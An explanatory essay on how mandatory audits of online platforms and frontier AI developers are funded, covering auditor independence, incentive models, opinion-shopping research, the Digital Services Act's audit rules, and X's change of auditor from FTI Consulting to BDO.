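# Who chooses and pays the auditor: funding mandatory audits of online platforms and frontier AI developers

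## What a mandatory audit is and how its funding can be arranged

A mandatory audit is an examination that the law requires a company to undergo. An outside body checks the company's accounts, products or conduct against stated criteria and reports its conclusion to people who cannot check for themselves. The most familiar form is the yearly audit of financial statements, on which investors and lenders rely. Governments also use this method in other fields. In the United States, private assessors examine imported food, children's products, medical devices and workplace electrical equipment in place of government inspectors. The companies under examination generally hire and pay these assessors, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies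 on procedure.

The European Union adopted this method in the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on the duties of online platforms and other intermediaries. The Act requires every very large online platform to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. Very large online platforms here include both platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise the same question of who should choose the auditor and who should pay.

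The regulation of online platforms and of frontier AI developers has begun to overlap. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT, the chatbot made by frontier AI developer OpenAI, as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, with 159.1 million monthly users, according to the Commission's list of designated services. That day's decisions brought the number of designated services to 28, by the count in Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the audits to cover ChatGPT's search function once the obligations start in January 2027, but leave open how much of the rest of the chatbot the Act will cover.

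### From criteria to conclusion

Accountants class an audit as a type of assurance engagement, all of which involve three parties. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), names them as the practitioner, who does the checking; the responsible party, who answers for the information being checked; and the intended users of the report. In a platform audit, the practitioner is the auditing firm, the responsible party is the platform, and the intended users are regulators and the public, who usually have no contract with the auditing firm.

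Besides the three parties, an engagement needs a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. Under the DSA, for example, platforms must publish transparency reports on how they moderate content. The auditor turns that duty into criteria: the report must appear on time and in the right format, be complete, and give accurate figures broken down by category of illegal content. The auditor then gathers evidence, perhaps by comparing a sample of moderation decisions from the platform's database with the published totals. If the two agree closely enough, the auditor concludes that the platform complied.

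Other duties are much harder to turn into criteria. The auditor must also judge whether a platform's measures against risks to society are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", in the words of the European Commission's detailed audit rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. In financial auditing, most criteria come from an accounting framework developed over decades. Without such a framework, the conclusion depends more on the auditor's judgement, so the choice of auditor matters more.

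An audit aims to provide reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as a "high but not absolute" level. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), when the subject is past financial information, accountants reserve the word "audit" for engagements at that level and call a lighter check, which provides limited assurance, a "review".

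Audit risk is the chance that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion, and auditors divide it into three parts. Inherent risk comes from the service itself. For example, a video platform popular with children has more ways to breach a duty to protect minors than a hotel-booking site. Control risk is the chance that the company's internal checks fail to prevent or catch an error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses the error. The auditor can only estimate inherent and control risk, because they depend on the company and its service, but can lower detection risk by running more tests or taking larger samples. This extra work takes staff time, so in practice the fee limits how much evidence the auditor can collect.

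### The possible conclusions

A financial audit ordinarily results in an unmodified, or "clean", opinion. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), issued by the Irish audit regulator IAASA, sets out three alternatives. If the auditor has enough evidence and finds a material misstatement (one large enough to matter) confined to part of the accounts, it gives a qualified opinion, which says the accounts are sound "except for" that part. If the misstatement is instead pervasive, meaning that it undermines the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. If the auditor could not get enough evidence, and the undetected errors might be both material and pervasive, it issues a disclaimer of opinion, stating that it reaches no conclusion.

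A disclaimer can mean that the company obstructed the audit, though it does not mean that the company failed. When managers restrict an audit after it has begun, IAASA requires the auditor to ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells those who oversee the managers and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that also fails and the possible errors are serious enough, the auditor withdraws, or disclaims an opinion if withdrawal is not practicable.

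The DSA has a simpler scale, on which the auditor's conclusion for each legal duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" still means that the platform complied. The auditor may suggest improvements or criticise the benchmarks by which the platform measures itself, but the comments may not cast doubt on compliance. The Act has no separate category for a disclaimer of opinion, but an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why in the report, which amounts to a disclaimer on that point.

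The auditor then combines the separate conclusions into one overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. A platform that breaches one duty for part of a year therefore receives the same overall opinion as one that breaches twenty. Some auditors have tried to make finer distinctions. For example, the audit report on YouTube that Google (2024) published has a label for partial compliance, "negative – except for", which resembles a qualified opinion in financial auditing.

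The difference between a clean conclusion and anything worse matters a good deal in practice. In a 2010 Green Paper (a consultation document) on financial auditing, the European Commission described an "all or nothing" climate in which qualifications had become "anathema to both clients and auditors". An auditor deciding whether to record a fault as a comment or a breach knows that the client would prefer a comment.

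### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditor independence has two separate conditions. Independence in fact, also called independence of mind, means that the auditor reaches a conclusion without giving way to outside influence. Independence in appearance means that an impartial observer would believe the auditor has done so. IESBA, the international board that sets ethical standards for accountants, requires both, and tests appearance by asking what a "reasonable and informed third party" would think.

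An auditor can be independent without appearing so, or the reverse. One that earns most of its income from a single client may report honestly, but no sensible observer would take that on trust. Another may have no visible tie to the company and still soften its report in the hope of future work. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so rules on independence mostly regulate what an observer can see: fees, contracts, shareholdings and the length of the relationship.

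IESBA sorts the dangers into five types of threat. A self-interest threat arises when the auditor stands to gain or lose money depending on the outcome, and a self-review threat arises when it checks its own work. An advocacy threat arises when the auditor promotes the client's cause, a familiarity threat when their relationship is long or close, and an intimidation threat when the client pressures the auditor, for example by hinting at dismissal. How an audit is funded most directly affects the self-interest and intimidation threats.

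Common labels can hide these differences. EU law calls the platform audits "independent". ACUS calls assessors "third parties" even where the regulated company hires them. AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, a joint statement with the research group AI Forensics, uses "second-party" for auditors whom the platform hires and pays, and "third-party" only for researchers who have no contract with the platform they examine. The statement also warns of audit capture, in which the auditor serves the audited firm's interests instead of the public's or the regulator's.

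### Five choices in any audit regime

An audit law must either settle five questions or leave them to the market: who selects the auditor, who sets the fee, who bears the cost, who can end the contract, and who checks the auditor's work. The European Commission's 2010 Green Paper raised the possibility of a system in which a third party, perhaps a regulator, would take over the "appointment, remuneration and duration of the engagement" from the company.

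ACUS separates accreditation rules, which determine who may act as an assessor, from selection rules, which govern how a company picks among accredited assessors. A law can therefore limit the audited company's choice without removing it. It can also give the choice to a regulator, an insurer or a lottery.

Setting the auditor's fee is separate from choosing the auditor. The audited company may negotiate the fee with bidders, or a public body may set a fee schedule. If a regulator chooses the auditor but leaves the price to the company, the company can still push for a small budget, which limits how many tests the auditor can run. Some laws also restrict the form of the fee. The DSA, for example, forbids fees that depend on the audit's result.

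A company can bear the cost of an audit without controlling the payment, and much of the argument over audit funding depends on this distinction. Under the DSA, platforms pay for both their audits and the Commission's supervision, but they control only the audit payment. Article 37, as copied in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to undergo audits "at their own expense", and in practice each platform picks an auditor, agrees a price and pays the bill. The platforms also pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee. According to Recital 101 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission estimates what its supervision will cost and charges each platform in proportion to its number of users, up to a ceiling. A platform that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different auditor the next year, but it cannot take its supervisory fee to another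 supervisor if it dislikes the Commission's findings.

Ending the audited firm's control over its auditor does not require taxpayers to fund the audit. In most alternatives the firm still pays, but through an intermediary. There are exceptions: a government can pay from general taxation, and AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics ask for funding for non-profit auditors that does not depend on demand from platforms.

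The power to end an auditor's contract includes the power not to renew it. An auditor who has a one-year contract and hopes for a second is in a weaker position than one the client cannot remove for five years, even if the same client chose both and pays them the same fee.

Finally, somebody may check the auditor. ACUS suggests that an agency re-examine a certain number of assessments each year, or buy regulated products off the shelf and test them. The agency can also suspend or expel assessors who break the rules. A backcheck is an independent repeat of part of an audit to see whether the auditor reported truthfully. Without such checks, a regulator can't easily tell whether a favourable report reflects a well-run company or a lenient auditor.

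### The main designs

In a firm-pays audit, the arrangement used under the DSA, the audited firm selects the auditor, agrees the fee and pays it directly. Rotation keeps that arrangement but ends an auditor's work for one client after a fixed number of years. Under assignment, a regulator, another body or a lottery selects the auditor. A pooled fund pays auditors from the contributions of many firms, often collected through a levy, a compulsory charge on regulated firms. An insurer can also hire the auditor to assess a company's risk before selling it cover. In regulator-run testing, public officials do the examination themselves.

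The table gives each design in its usual form.

| Design | Selects the auditor | Sets the fee | Bears the cost | Can end the contract | Checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-pays audit | Audited firm | Audited firm and auditor, by negotiation | Audited firm | Audited firm | Regulator or professional oversight body, if the law provides for one |
| Rotation | Audited firm, which must change auditor at the time limit | Audited firm and auditor, by negotiation | Audited firm | Audited firm, until the time limit ends the work in any case | As in a firm-pays audit; the next auditor may also find earlier errors |
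| Assignment | Regulator, other body or lottery | Assigning body, or the audited firm by negotiation | Audited firm | Assigning body | Assigning body or regulator |
| Pooled fund | Fund's managers or a regulator; in some versions the audited firm | Fund's managers or a regulator | Audited firms jointly, through contributions or a levy | Fund's managers or a regulator | Fund's managers or a regulator |
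| Insurer | Insurer | Insurer and auditor, by negotiation | Audited firm, through its premium | Insurer | Insurer, which pays claims if the auditor misses a fault |
| Regulator-run testing | No outside auditor; the regulator's staff do the work | No fee; the regulator's budget sets the limit | Regulated firms through a levy, or taxpayers | No contract to end | Courts, parliament or a public audit office |

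Rotation changes the least of these arrangements because it affects only how long an auditor works for the same company. Assignment removes the company's choice of auditor, while a pooled fund removes its direct payment to the auditor. A law could adopt assignment alone, with a regulator naming the auditor and the company paying the invoice, or a pooled fund alone, with the company choosing an auditor from a list and the fund paying. It could also combine the two and add backchecks, in which case the company would still bear the cost but would neither choose the auditor nor pay it directly.

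## Why an auditor paid by its client may report too kindly

The standard account of how a client's power to change auditors affects the audit comes from the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo. Her 1981 paper, *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. The hope of keeping a client can make an auditor less likely to do either.

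*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) retraces DeAngelo's reasoning. A new auditor has to learn how the client's systems work, so the first audit costs it more than later ones. Suppose the first audit of a platform costs €2.4 million, each later one costs €1.6 million, and the fee for each audit is €2 million. The auditor loses €0.4 million in the first year and earns €0.4 million in every later year. Rival bidders can foresee those later profits and will cut their opening price to win them, which is known as low-balling. Over the whole relationship, competition may leave the winner with no more than a normal return. After the first year, however, the auditor can recover its early loss only by keeping the client.

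Any profit that an auditor expects from next year's contract gives the client some leverage, whatever its source. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown the learning effect to be large, but the argument doesn't depend on that effect.

### What a critical report costs the auditor

The DSA bans fees that depend on the audit's result, so the auditor earns the same fee this year whatever it concludes. The ban doesn't protect the fees the auditor hopes to earn in later years, because the client still decides whether to renew the contract.

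A simple model shows roughly how large this incentive is. Let F be the yearly fee and m the share of it that is profit, so that the auditor earns mF a year. The client renews with probability s₀ after a kind report and with a lower probability s₁ after a critical one. The auditor discounts future income at a yearly rate r. We also assume that a critical report affects only the next renewal, so if the client renews anyway, the renewal probability returns to s₀.

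Let V be the value today of all expected future profit after a kind report. With probability s₀ the auditor earns mF next year and is then in the same position as now, so V = s₀(mF + V)/(1 + r). Solving for V gives s₀mF/(1 + r − s₀). After a critical report only the first renewal chance differs, so the value is s₁mF/(1 + r − s₀). The difference between the two is what a critical report costs the auditor:

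**cost = mF(s₀ − s₁) / (1 + r − s₀)**

But an auditor that reports too kindly risks exposure. Let p be the probability that someone later exposes the report, and L the auditor's total loss if that happens, including fines, damages and lost business. The auditor is better off financially reporting honestly when the expected loss, pL, is greater than the cost above.

An auditor might earn a 20% profit margin on a €2 million fee, with a 90% chance of renewal after a kind report and a 50% chance after a critical one. At a discount rate of 10%, its future profit would be worth €1.8 million after a kind report and €1 million after a critical one, so the critical report would cost it €0.8 million. If being exposed for an overly kind report would cost it €20 million, an honest critical report would be more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 4%.

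These numbers are illustrative, though s₀ is realistic. According to *Data Points*, a publication of the US audit regulator PCAOB, an average of 11% of companies changed auditor each year between 2005 and 2024. s₁ is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If s₁, the chance of renewal after a critical report, were 0.8, the cost would fall to €0.2 million and the threshold to 1%. A client that is more loyal in ordinary times has more leverage. Raising s₀ to 0.95 while leaving s₁ at 0.5 increases the cost to €1.2 million. If the client also buys consulting or other services from the auditor, the calculation should include the profit on those too.

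### Which term each reform changes

The alternatives to a firm-pays audit, and the safeguards that a law can add to it, affect different parts of this calculation.

| Reform | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on result-dependent fees | This year's fee no longer varies with the conclusion | The whole cost calculated above |
| Rotation | Fewer renewals are at stake | The gap between s₀ and s₁ until the final year |
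| Fixed term without dismissal | s₀ and s₁ both equal 1 during the term | Any renewal at the end of the term |
| Fee schedule | F, and through it m | The gap between s₀ and s₁ |
| Assignment | s₀ and s₁ no longer depend on the client | A wish to please the assigning body |
| Pooled fund | The source of F | The gap between s₀ and s₁, if the client still selects the auditor |
| Payment by an insurer | The insurer decides on renewal | A wish to please the insurer |
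| Regulator-run testing | No contract to renew | Outside pressure on the regulator |
| Backchecks | Higher p | The cost of a critical report |
| Fines and legal liability | Higher L | The cost of a critical report |

Under a rotation rule, a critical report costs the auditor less as the time limit approaches. With n renewals left, the cost is the figure in the formula multiplied by 1 − (s₀/(1 + r))ⁿ. In the example, it is about €0.67 million with nine renewals left, €0.15 million with one left, and zero in the final year. A rotation rule with a long limit therefore does little to reduce an auditor's incentive to report too kindly in its first years with a client.

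### Do clients really punish critical auditors?

Auditor dismissals provide some evidence for a gap between s₀ and s₁. Companies whose earnings fall just short of analysts' forecasts are more likely to fire their auditors, according to research by Eric Lohwasser described in Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023). Such a company might have met the forecast if its auditor had allowed slightly more generous accounting.

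Research on opinion shopping tests the point more directly. Early American studies found that when companies changed auditor, the new auditor's first opinion was generally no better than the old auditor's last, and concluded that shopping was futile. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) argued that this was the wrong comparison. A company in decline may get a bad opinion from its new auditor and still have gained from the change, because the old auditor would have been even more likely to give one.

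Lennox instead used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed, to estimate each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion under either choice and compare the estimates with what companies did. US companies tended to dismiss their auditors when a new one was less likely to issue an unfavourable opinion. By Lennox's estimate, opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's audit, were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals than of others. But independent directors were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved.

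Combining the 17% with the PCAOB's 11% rate of auditor changes suggests that fewer than 2% of companies in a given year successfully shop for a better opinion by dismissing their auditor. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods. It also misses clients that get their way by threatening to leave, since no dismissal is recorded.

Changing auditors can affect a company's accounts. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors* reports that, after switching, US companies more often revised accounting estimates in ways that raised their reported income. Companies that did so were more likely to restate their earnings downward later. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) reports that Chinese companies that pressed their audit firm to replace the partner in charge were more likely to succeed when they were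 economically important to the firm, as one would expect if a larger mF raises the cost of refusing.

However, some companies may have good reason to seek a second opinion. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) covers US companies that avoided a warning about their survival by moving to another office of the same audit firm. Successful switching was more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy. Successful switchers tended to choose offices that issued few false warnings, and their later earnings were of higher quality than those of companies that tried and failed. A rule against replacing auditors would also protect auditors who are wrong.

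### Bias that the auditor does not notice

The model describes an auditor who knowingly weighs honesty against profit, but much leniency may not be deliberate. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest gradually compromise professionals, often without their awareness.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this on 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor judged five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%, although the client was hypothetical and nobody's pay was at stake.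 The difference was modest but statistically significant. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not significant. The participants had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form mentioned auditor bias and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had just collapsed.

A second experiment separated the effect of money from that of the role. Moore and colleagues put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for either side, to negotiate the sale of a company. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to a valuation by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Whether agents received a flat fee, a payment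 tied to the price, or the prospect of more work from the same client made no significant difference to their private estimates. Buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's valuation.

If auditors behave the same way, higher penalties will do less than the formula implies, because an auditor who sincerely believes a report is fair sees no risk of a penalty. Moore and colleagues add that penalties are distant and uncertain, while the client is present and familiar. A pooled fund might not help much either if the auditor still thinks of the company as its client. But the agents in the second experiment openly took sides, which auditors are not supposed to do, and no participant in either experiment faced punishment for a false report.

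### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Defenders of the firm-pays audit reply that a good auditor has too much to lose by being lenient, an argument DeAngelo also made. If an auditor risks losing all its clients when its leniency is exposed, the profits it expects from them act as a "collateral bond", in Simunic and Stein's paraphrase. In the worked example, each client is worth €1.8 million in future profit, so a lenient auditor with ten other clients on the same terms would put €18 million at risk, close to the €20 million assumed for L. If it had only one other client and faced no fines or damages, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 44%. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats income spread over many clients as the key private incentive for careful auditing.

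Some evidence supports this view. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite studies in which auditors reported more conservatively when a client was large relative to the local office, the opposite of what a model based only on fees would predict. The press can also make exposure more likely or more damaging. University of Arkansas' *Study Finds ‘Big 4’ Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage* describes research in which the largest firms changed their behaviour after critical national coverage.

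An auditor's customers are the companies it audits, and they may not want a strict auditor. *Don't make me look bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2019) studied US audit offices that reported material weaknesses in their clients' internal controls. For each additional critical opinion, an office's number of clients grew 2.2% more slowly over the next year and its fees 6.1% more slowly. These figures leave out clients that received such an opinion and then left, so the effect comes from other companies. The evidence is correlational, but it considerably weakens DeAngelo's argument, because the clients who are supposed to punish leniency seem to avoid auditors known for strictness, so a critical report costs an auditor more than the formula gives.

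Studies that Cowle and Rowe review also find that auditors lose business when a client has to correct its published accounts. Companies therefore seem to penalise auditors both for strictness and for public failure. Leniency is safer for auditors when failures rarely come to light, and investors may be less watchful in good times. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a study that found more opinion shopping, in which companies seek an auditor who will give a favourable opinion, on internal controls when investor sentiment was high.

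### Who would want a strict report?

In financial auditing, a company that wants to sell shares has a reason to accept a strict auditor, because it benefits when investors trust the auditor. Simunic and Stein note that companies often move from a local accountant to a well-known national firm when they first sell securities to the public.

It is less clear who plays this role when an audit concerns safety or harm to the public. A teenager harmed by a video platform has not bought anything because of its audit report, and would struggle to prove in court that a lenient auditor caused the harm. Investors, insurers and business customers may read the report, but they care mostly about harms that could cost them money, so the role is left to the regulator.

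Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities in the United States, show what can happen when a regulator is the main reader. The law requires them to file audited accounts with regulators, but their managers can choose the auditor and keep almost everything except the balance sheet confidential. Kowaleski (2022), in *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, compared privately owned broker-dealers' figures before and after the audit to see which auditors corrected material errors. Larger audit firms did better, as DeAngelo would predict. But partners who specialised in broker-dealers did worse than other partners, mainly because of specialists at small firms, although specialists do better in most other industries. The broker-dealer specialists also charged less and worked fewer hours. Kowaleski's explanation is that clients with little interest in a good audit hire undemanding auditors, who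 then gain market share.

Official inspectors found that over 80% of the broker-dealer audits they examined broke auditing standards, but Kowaleski found only nine lawsuits against broker-dealer auditors that led to a court opinion, out of more than 100,000 audit reports over 43 years. Platforms' audit reports are public, which should make poor work easier to spot, but as with broker-dealers, the main reader is a regulator and the client chooses the auditor.

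A regulator can take the investor's place only if it gives a strict auditor's approval more weight than a lenient one's. If it treats all clean reports the same, a platform gains nothing by hiring a strict auditor. If it investigates mainly after negative reports, platforms with strict auditors will be investigated more often, which discourages platforms from hiring them and widens the gap between s₀ and s₁.

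### Paying AI auditors to look harder

A government could also reward careful auditing directly. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) compares ways of doing this using a game-theory model of AI auditing. In the model, a careful auditor catches unsafe development 60% of the time, while a careless one never does. Careful work leaves the auditor one unit of money worse off per client. AI companies know whether their auditor is careful before they decide whether to develop unsafely, but the government does not.

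A flat subsidy to every auditor changes nothing, since careless work remains more profitable. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails. Companies that face a careful auditor behave safely, so the auditor finds nothing, earns no bounty and loses one unit. Auditors then stop working carefully, and the companies go back to neglecting safety.

Bova and colleagues recommend "Vigilant Incentives" instead. The government pays every auditor in advance, say 1.2 units per client, and takes the money back if it discovers unsafe conduct that the auditor missed. A careful auditor whose client behaves safely keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 units ahead, while a careless auditor, whose client behaves unsafely, loses the payment and ends up with nothing. In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, these payments made careful auditing common and reduced unsafe development, while bounties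 had a negligible effect. Even diverting a fifth of the money to bounties destabilised the scheme.

Bova and colleagues modeled whether auditors discover unsafe conduct, but not the temptation to keep quiet about it. They acknowledge that a company racing to be first to market might reward a compliant auditor with more than any government would pay. In the model, the government payments also had a weaker effect with ten AI companies than with fifty. And the scheme works only if the government can itself discover some of the unsafe conduct that auditors miss, which requires technical staff and access to information about the companies' systems.

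## How the Digital Services Act lets platforms choose and pay auditors

Article 37 of the DSA contains the main rules on platform audits, and the European Commission's 2024 delegated regulation adds the details. The Commission receives the finished audit report but has no say in choosing the auditor. Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* objects that the DSA could have assigned an independent body to identify competent auditors.

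### The rules on hiring

Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Independent audit*, limits what else an auditor may sell the platform. The auditor must not have sold it any non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months afterwards. The European Commission's examples include advising on internal controls, training staff, developing software and moderating content as a subcontractor. This keeps auditors from checking their own work, but the same firm may still audit the company's accounts, and the 12-month limit doesn't cover unrelated services such as tax advice.

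An auditor may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years. The first audits covered the year from August 2023, so no platform will have to change auditor because of this limit before 2033. Article 37 also bans fees that depend on the audit's result.

Before choosing an auditor, the platform must check that the firm meets these conditions and has the necessary expertise. It may rely on certifications and the auditor's own declarations. The platform therefore certifies that its auditor is independent of it, which makes some sense because it knows which other contracts the two have signed. The next check comes a year later, when the new audit must cover how the platform handled the previous one. If the same firm does both audits, it reviews its own appointment and only has to explain in its report how it stayed objective.

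To check whether a platform complied with the independence rules, the delegated regulation asks for a review of the previous year's audit. The accounting firm BDO, which audited the social media platform X in 2025, seems not to have done this review. According to BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), X complied with the rules, but the evidence BDO describes concerns its own independence, and a different firm had carried out the previous year's audit.

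The contract must list the duties the audit covers, the timetable, the procedure for requesting data and a way to settle disputes, but it need not state the fee. The parties must attach the contract to the audit report, but the platform may remove confidential information from the public version. In X's published copy of the BDO report, the page for the contract contains only the word "confidential", so the public cannot learn from it what X paid. Without knowing the fee, outsiders can't judge how much the auditor stood to lose, or whether the budget allowed for serious testing.

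The European Commission also tells platforms not to influence an auditor's methods or conclusions through contractual terms or other incentives. Offering a bonus for a better conclusion would clearly break this rule, but it is much less clear that replacing the auditor the following year would. Neither Article 37 nor the delegated regulation sets a minimum term for the auditor or requires the platform to explain a change.

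### An early warning about capture

Before the Act became law, Oxford researchers Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the Few* that very large platforms might use their market power against their new auditors, a threat they called "audit capture". Risks to society might then go undiscovered, or auditors might play them down.

In the interview *Powerful Platforms Should Be Regulated* (Laux and Sutcliffe, 2022), Laux said that only a few companies buy audits under the Digital Services Act, so an auditor who wants work may have to "play ball". Auditors also depend on the platform for data. Access to a platform's private data helps an academic auditor's career, and the best-paid jobs for a data scientist are likely to be in the industry under audit. Laux expected platforms to keep rehiring the auditors they liked until a few firms dominated the market.

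The remedies Laux discussed came mostly from financial regulation. They included mandatory rotation, a waiting period before auditors may take senior jobs with a former client, joint audits by two firms (as in France), and appointment of the auditor by the regulator. Laux also welcomed the 12-month limits on non-audit services that the European Parliament was then proposing.

Lawmakers adopted the 12-month limits and required rotation at long intervals. The Act allows a platform to hire several auditors but doesn't require it, and Article 37 sets no waiting period before individual auditors can take a job at the platform. Most importantly, platforms kept the power to appoint their auditors. The final Act's safeguards therefore deal mainly with an auditor's other ties to the platform, and much less with the audit contract itself.

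### What auditors found in the first two rounds

Nineteen platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms. Some clients are more valuable because they own several platforms. For example, EY audited Meta's Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube and Google Search.

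When the second round of audit reports came out in November 2025, only two of the original 19 platforms, X and the online marketplace AliExpress, had changed auditor. That is about 11%, the same as the average yearly rate among US companies in the PCAOB's figures. With so few platforms, the match may be a coincidence, but the rate does not suggest widespread opinion shopping.

Auditors often reached negative conclusions about the platforms that hired them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) lists at least one negative conclusion in every first-round report except Wikipedia's. Of the 18 platforms that received one, 16 kept the same auditor. In the second round, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion. KPMG audits platforms itself and has an interest in showing that auditors are willing to criticise, but anyone can check these counts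 against the published reports.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the capture argument, in which any negative conclusion puts the auditor's contract at risk. They also suggest that a single negative conclusion does a platform little harm. Under the DSA, unlike in financial auditing, nearly every audit finds a breach, so a negative overall opinion hardly distinguishes a platform from its competitors. A platform has more to lose from a negative conclusion on a duty it might be fined for breaching.

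KPMG also reports that negative conclusions fell from 11% of the total in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Part of this is probably real improvement, since platforms had a year to correct their procedures. But the percentages leave out the points on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with a disclaimer, as happened at X, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

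### X and its two auditors

X's first auditor was FTI Consulting, which is not one of the large accounting firms that dominate the market. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks, which are the dangers that a platform's design or use may pose to, for example, fundamental rights, public debate or public health. The Act requires platforms to assess these risks every year (Article 34) and to take measures against them (Article 35).

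FTI completed its report in August 2024 and was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on both duties. The Act requires a platform to reply to an audit that is not fully positive, and X's reply, its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), reproduces the findings. FTI had seen no evidence that X carried out its risk assessments "in a robust and effective way". It found that X used its recommender systems, the algorithms that select what users see, as a safeguard against some risks without properly assessing the risks they create. FTI also wanted X to examine its policy of leaving some borderline posts online while limiting their spread, which X had treated only as a safeguard. Albert adds that X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data but failed to produce the assessment.

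On Article 35, FTI found that X measured the success of its safeguards only by the amount of content on the platform that should not have been there. X therefore could not show that they reduced risk. FTI also could not confirm that X had adapted its algorithms to the risks it had identified.

X accepted some of FTI's smaller recommendations. For example, it repaired a faulty contact page and promised more detail in its transparency reports. But it refused to act on the negative finding about its risk assessments until the Commission made its decision, and it listed no alternative measures. X argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of Article 34 was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. According to Albert, X also rejected the recommendations on Article 35.

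Article 37 allows a platform to reject recommendations if it explains why, and X did. X's argument would have been stronger if the recommendations had conflicted with something the Commission might require, but FTI had mostly asked X to assess more of its own systems, which would have been useful under almost any reading of Article 34.

X then hired BDO on terms agreed in March 2025, about seven months into the period the audit would cover. BDO reached no conclusion on ten points that the Commission was investigating, including the main duties on systemic risk, and no negative conclusion on any other point.

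The table compares the two auditors on six duties.

| Duty | FTI Consulting, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish complete transparency reports (Article 15(1)) | Negative | Positive or positive with comments |
| Protect minors (Article 28(1)) | Negative | Positive or positive with comments |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| Consider how design and algorithms affect those risks (Article 34(2)) | Negative | No conclusion |
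| Keep the documents behind the assessment (Article 34(3)) | No conclusion | Positive or positive with comments |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | Negative | No conclusion |

X's two auditors reached different conclusions on the protection of minors, which the Commission was not investigating at X. FTI's main recommendation was strong age checks. X declined, arguing that few of its users are minors and that the Commission was about to issue guidance. A year later X's new auditor, BDO, found that X complied. X may have improved its protections in the meantime, or BDO may have read a vague duty more reasonably than FTI.

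Fourteen of BDO's 75 conclusions concern duties for which X reported no occurrences during the audit period. For these, BDO examined only how X had designed its procedures. One was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. An auditor could have questioned whether a platform of X's size had no such case in ten months. BDO also gave a fully positive conclusion on X's response to the previous audit. It wrote that X's reply set out the measures taken for any non-compliance, although X had listed none for Article 34(2).

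Albert argues that X replaced FTI, an inconvenient auditor, with BDO, which it could expect to withhold judgement. The evidence is circumstantial, since X may have had other reasons, such as price. But the case fits Lennox's account of opinion shopping, because FTI had already shown that it would reach conclusions during an investigation, while BDO belonged to an industry group that had published guidance against doing so.

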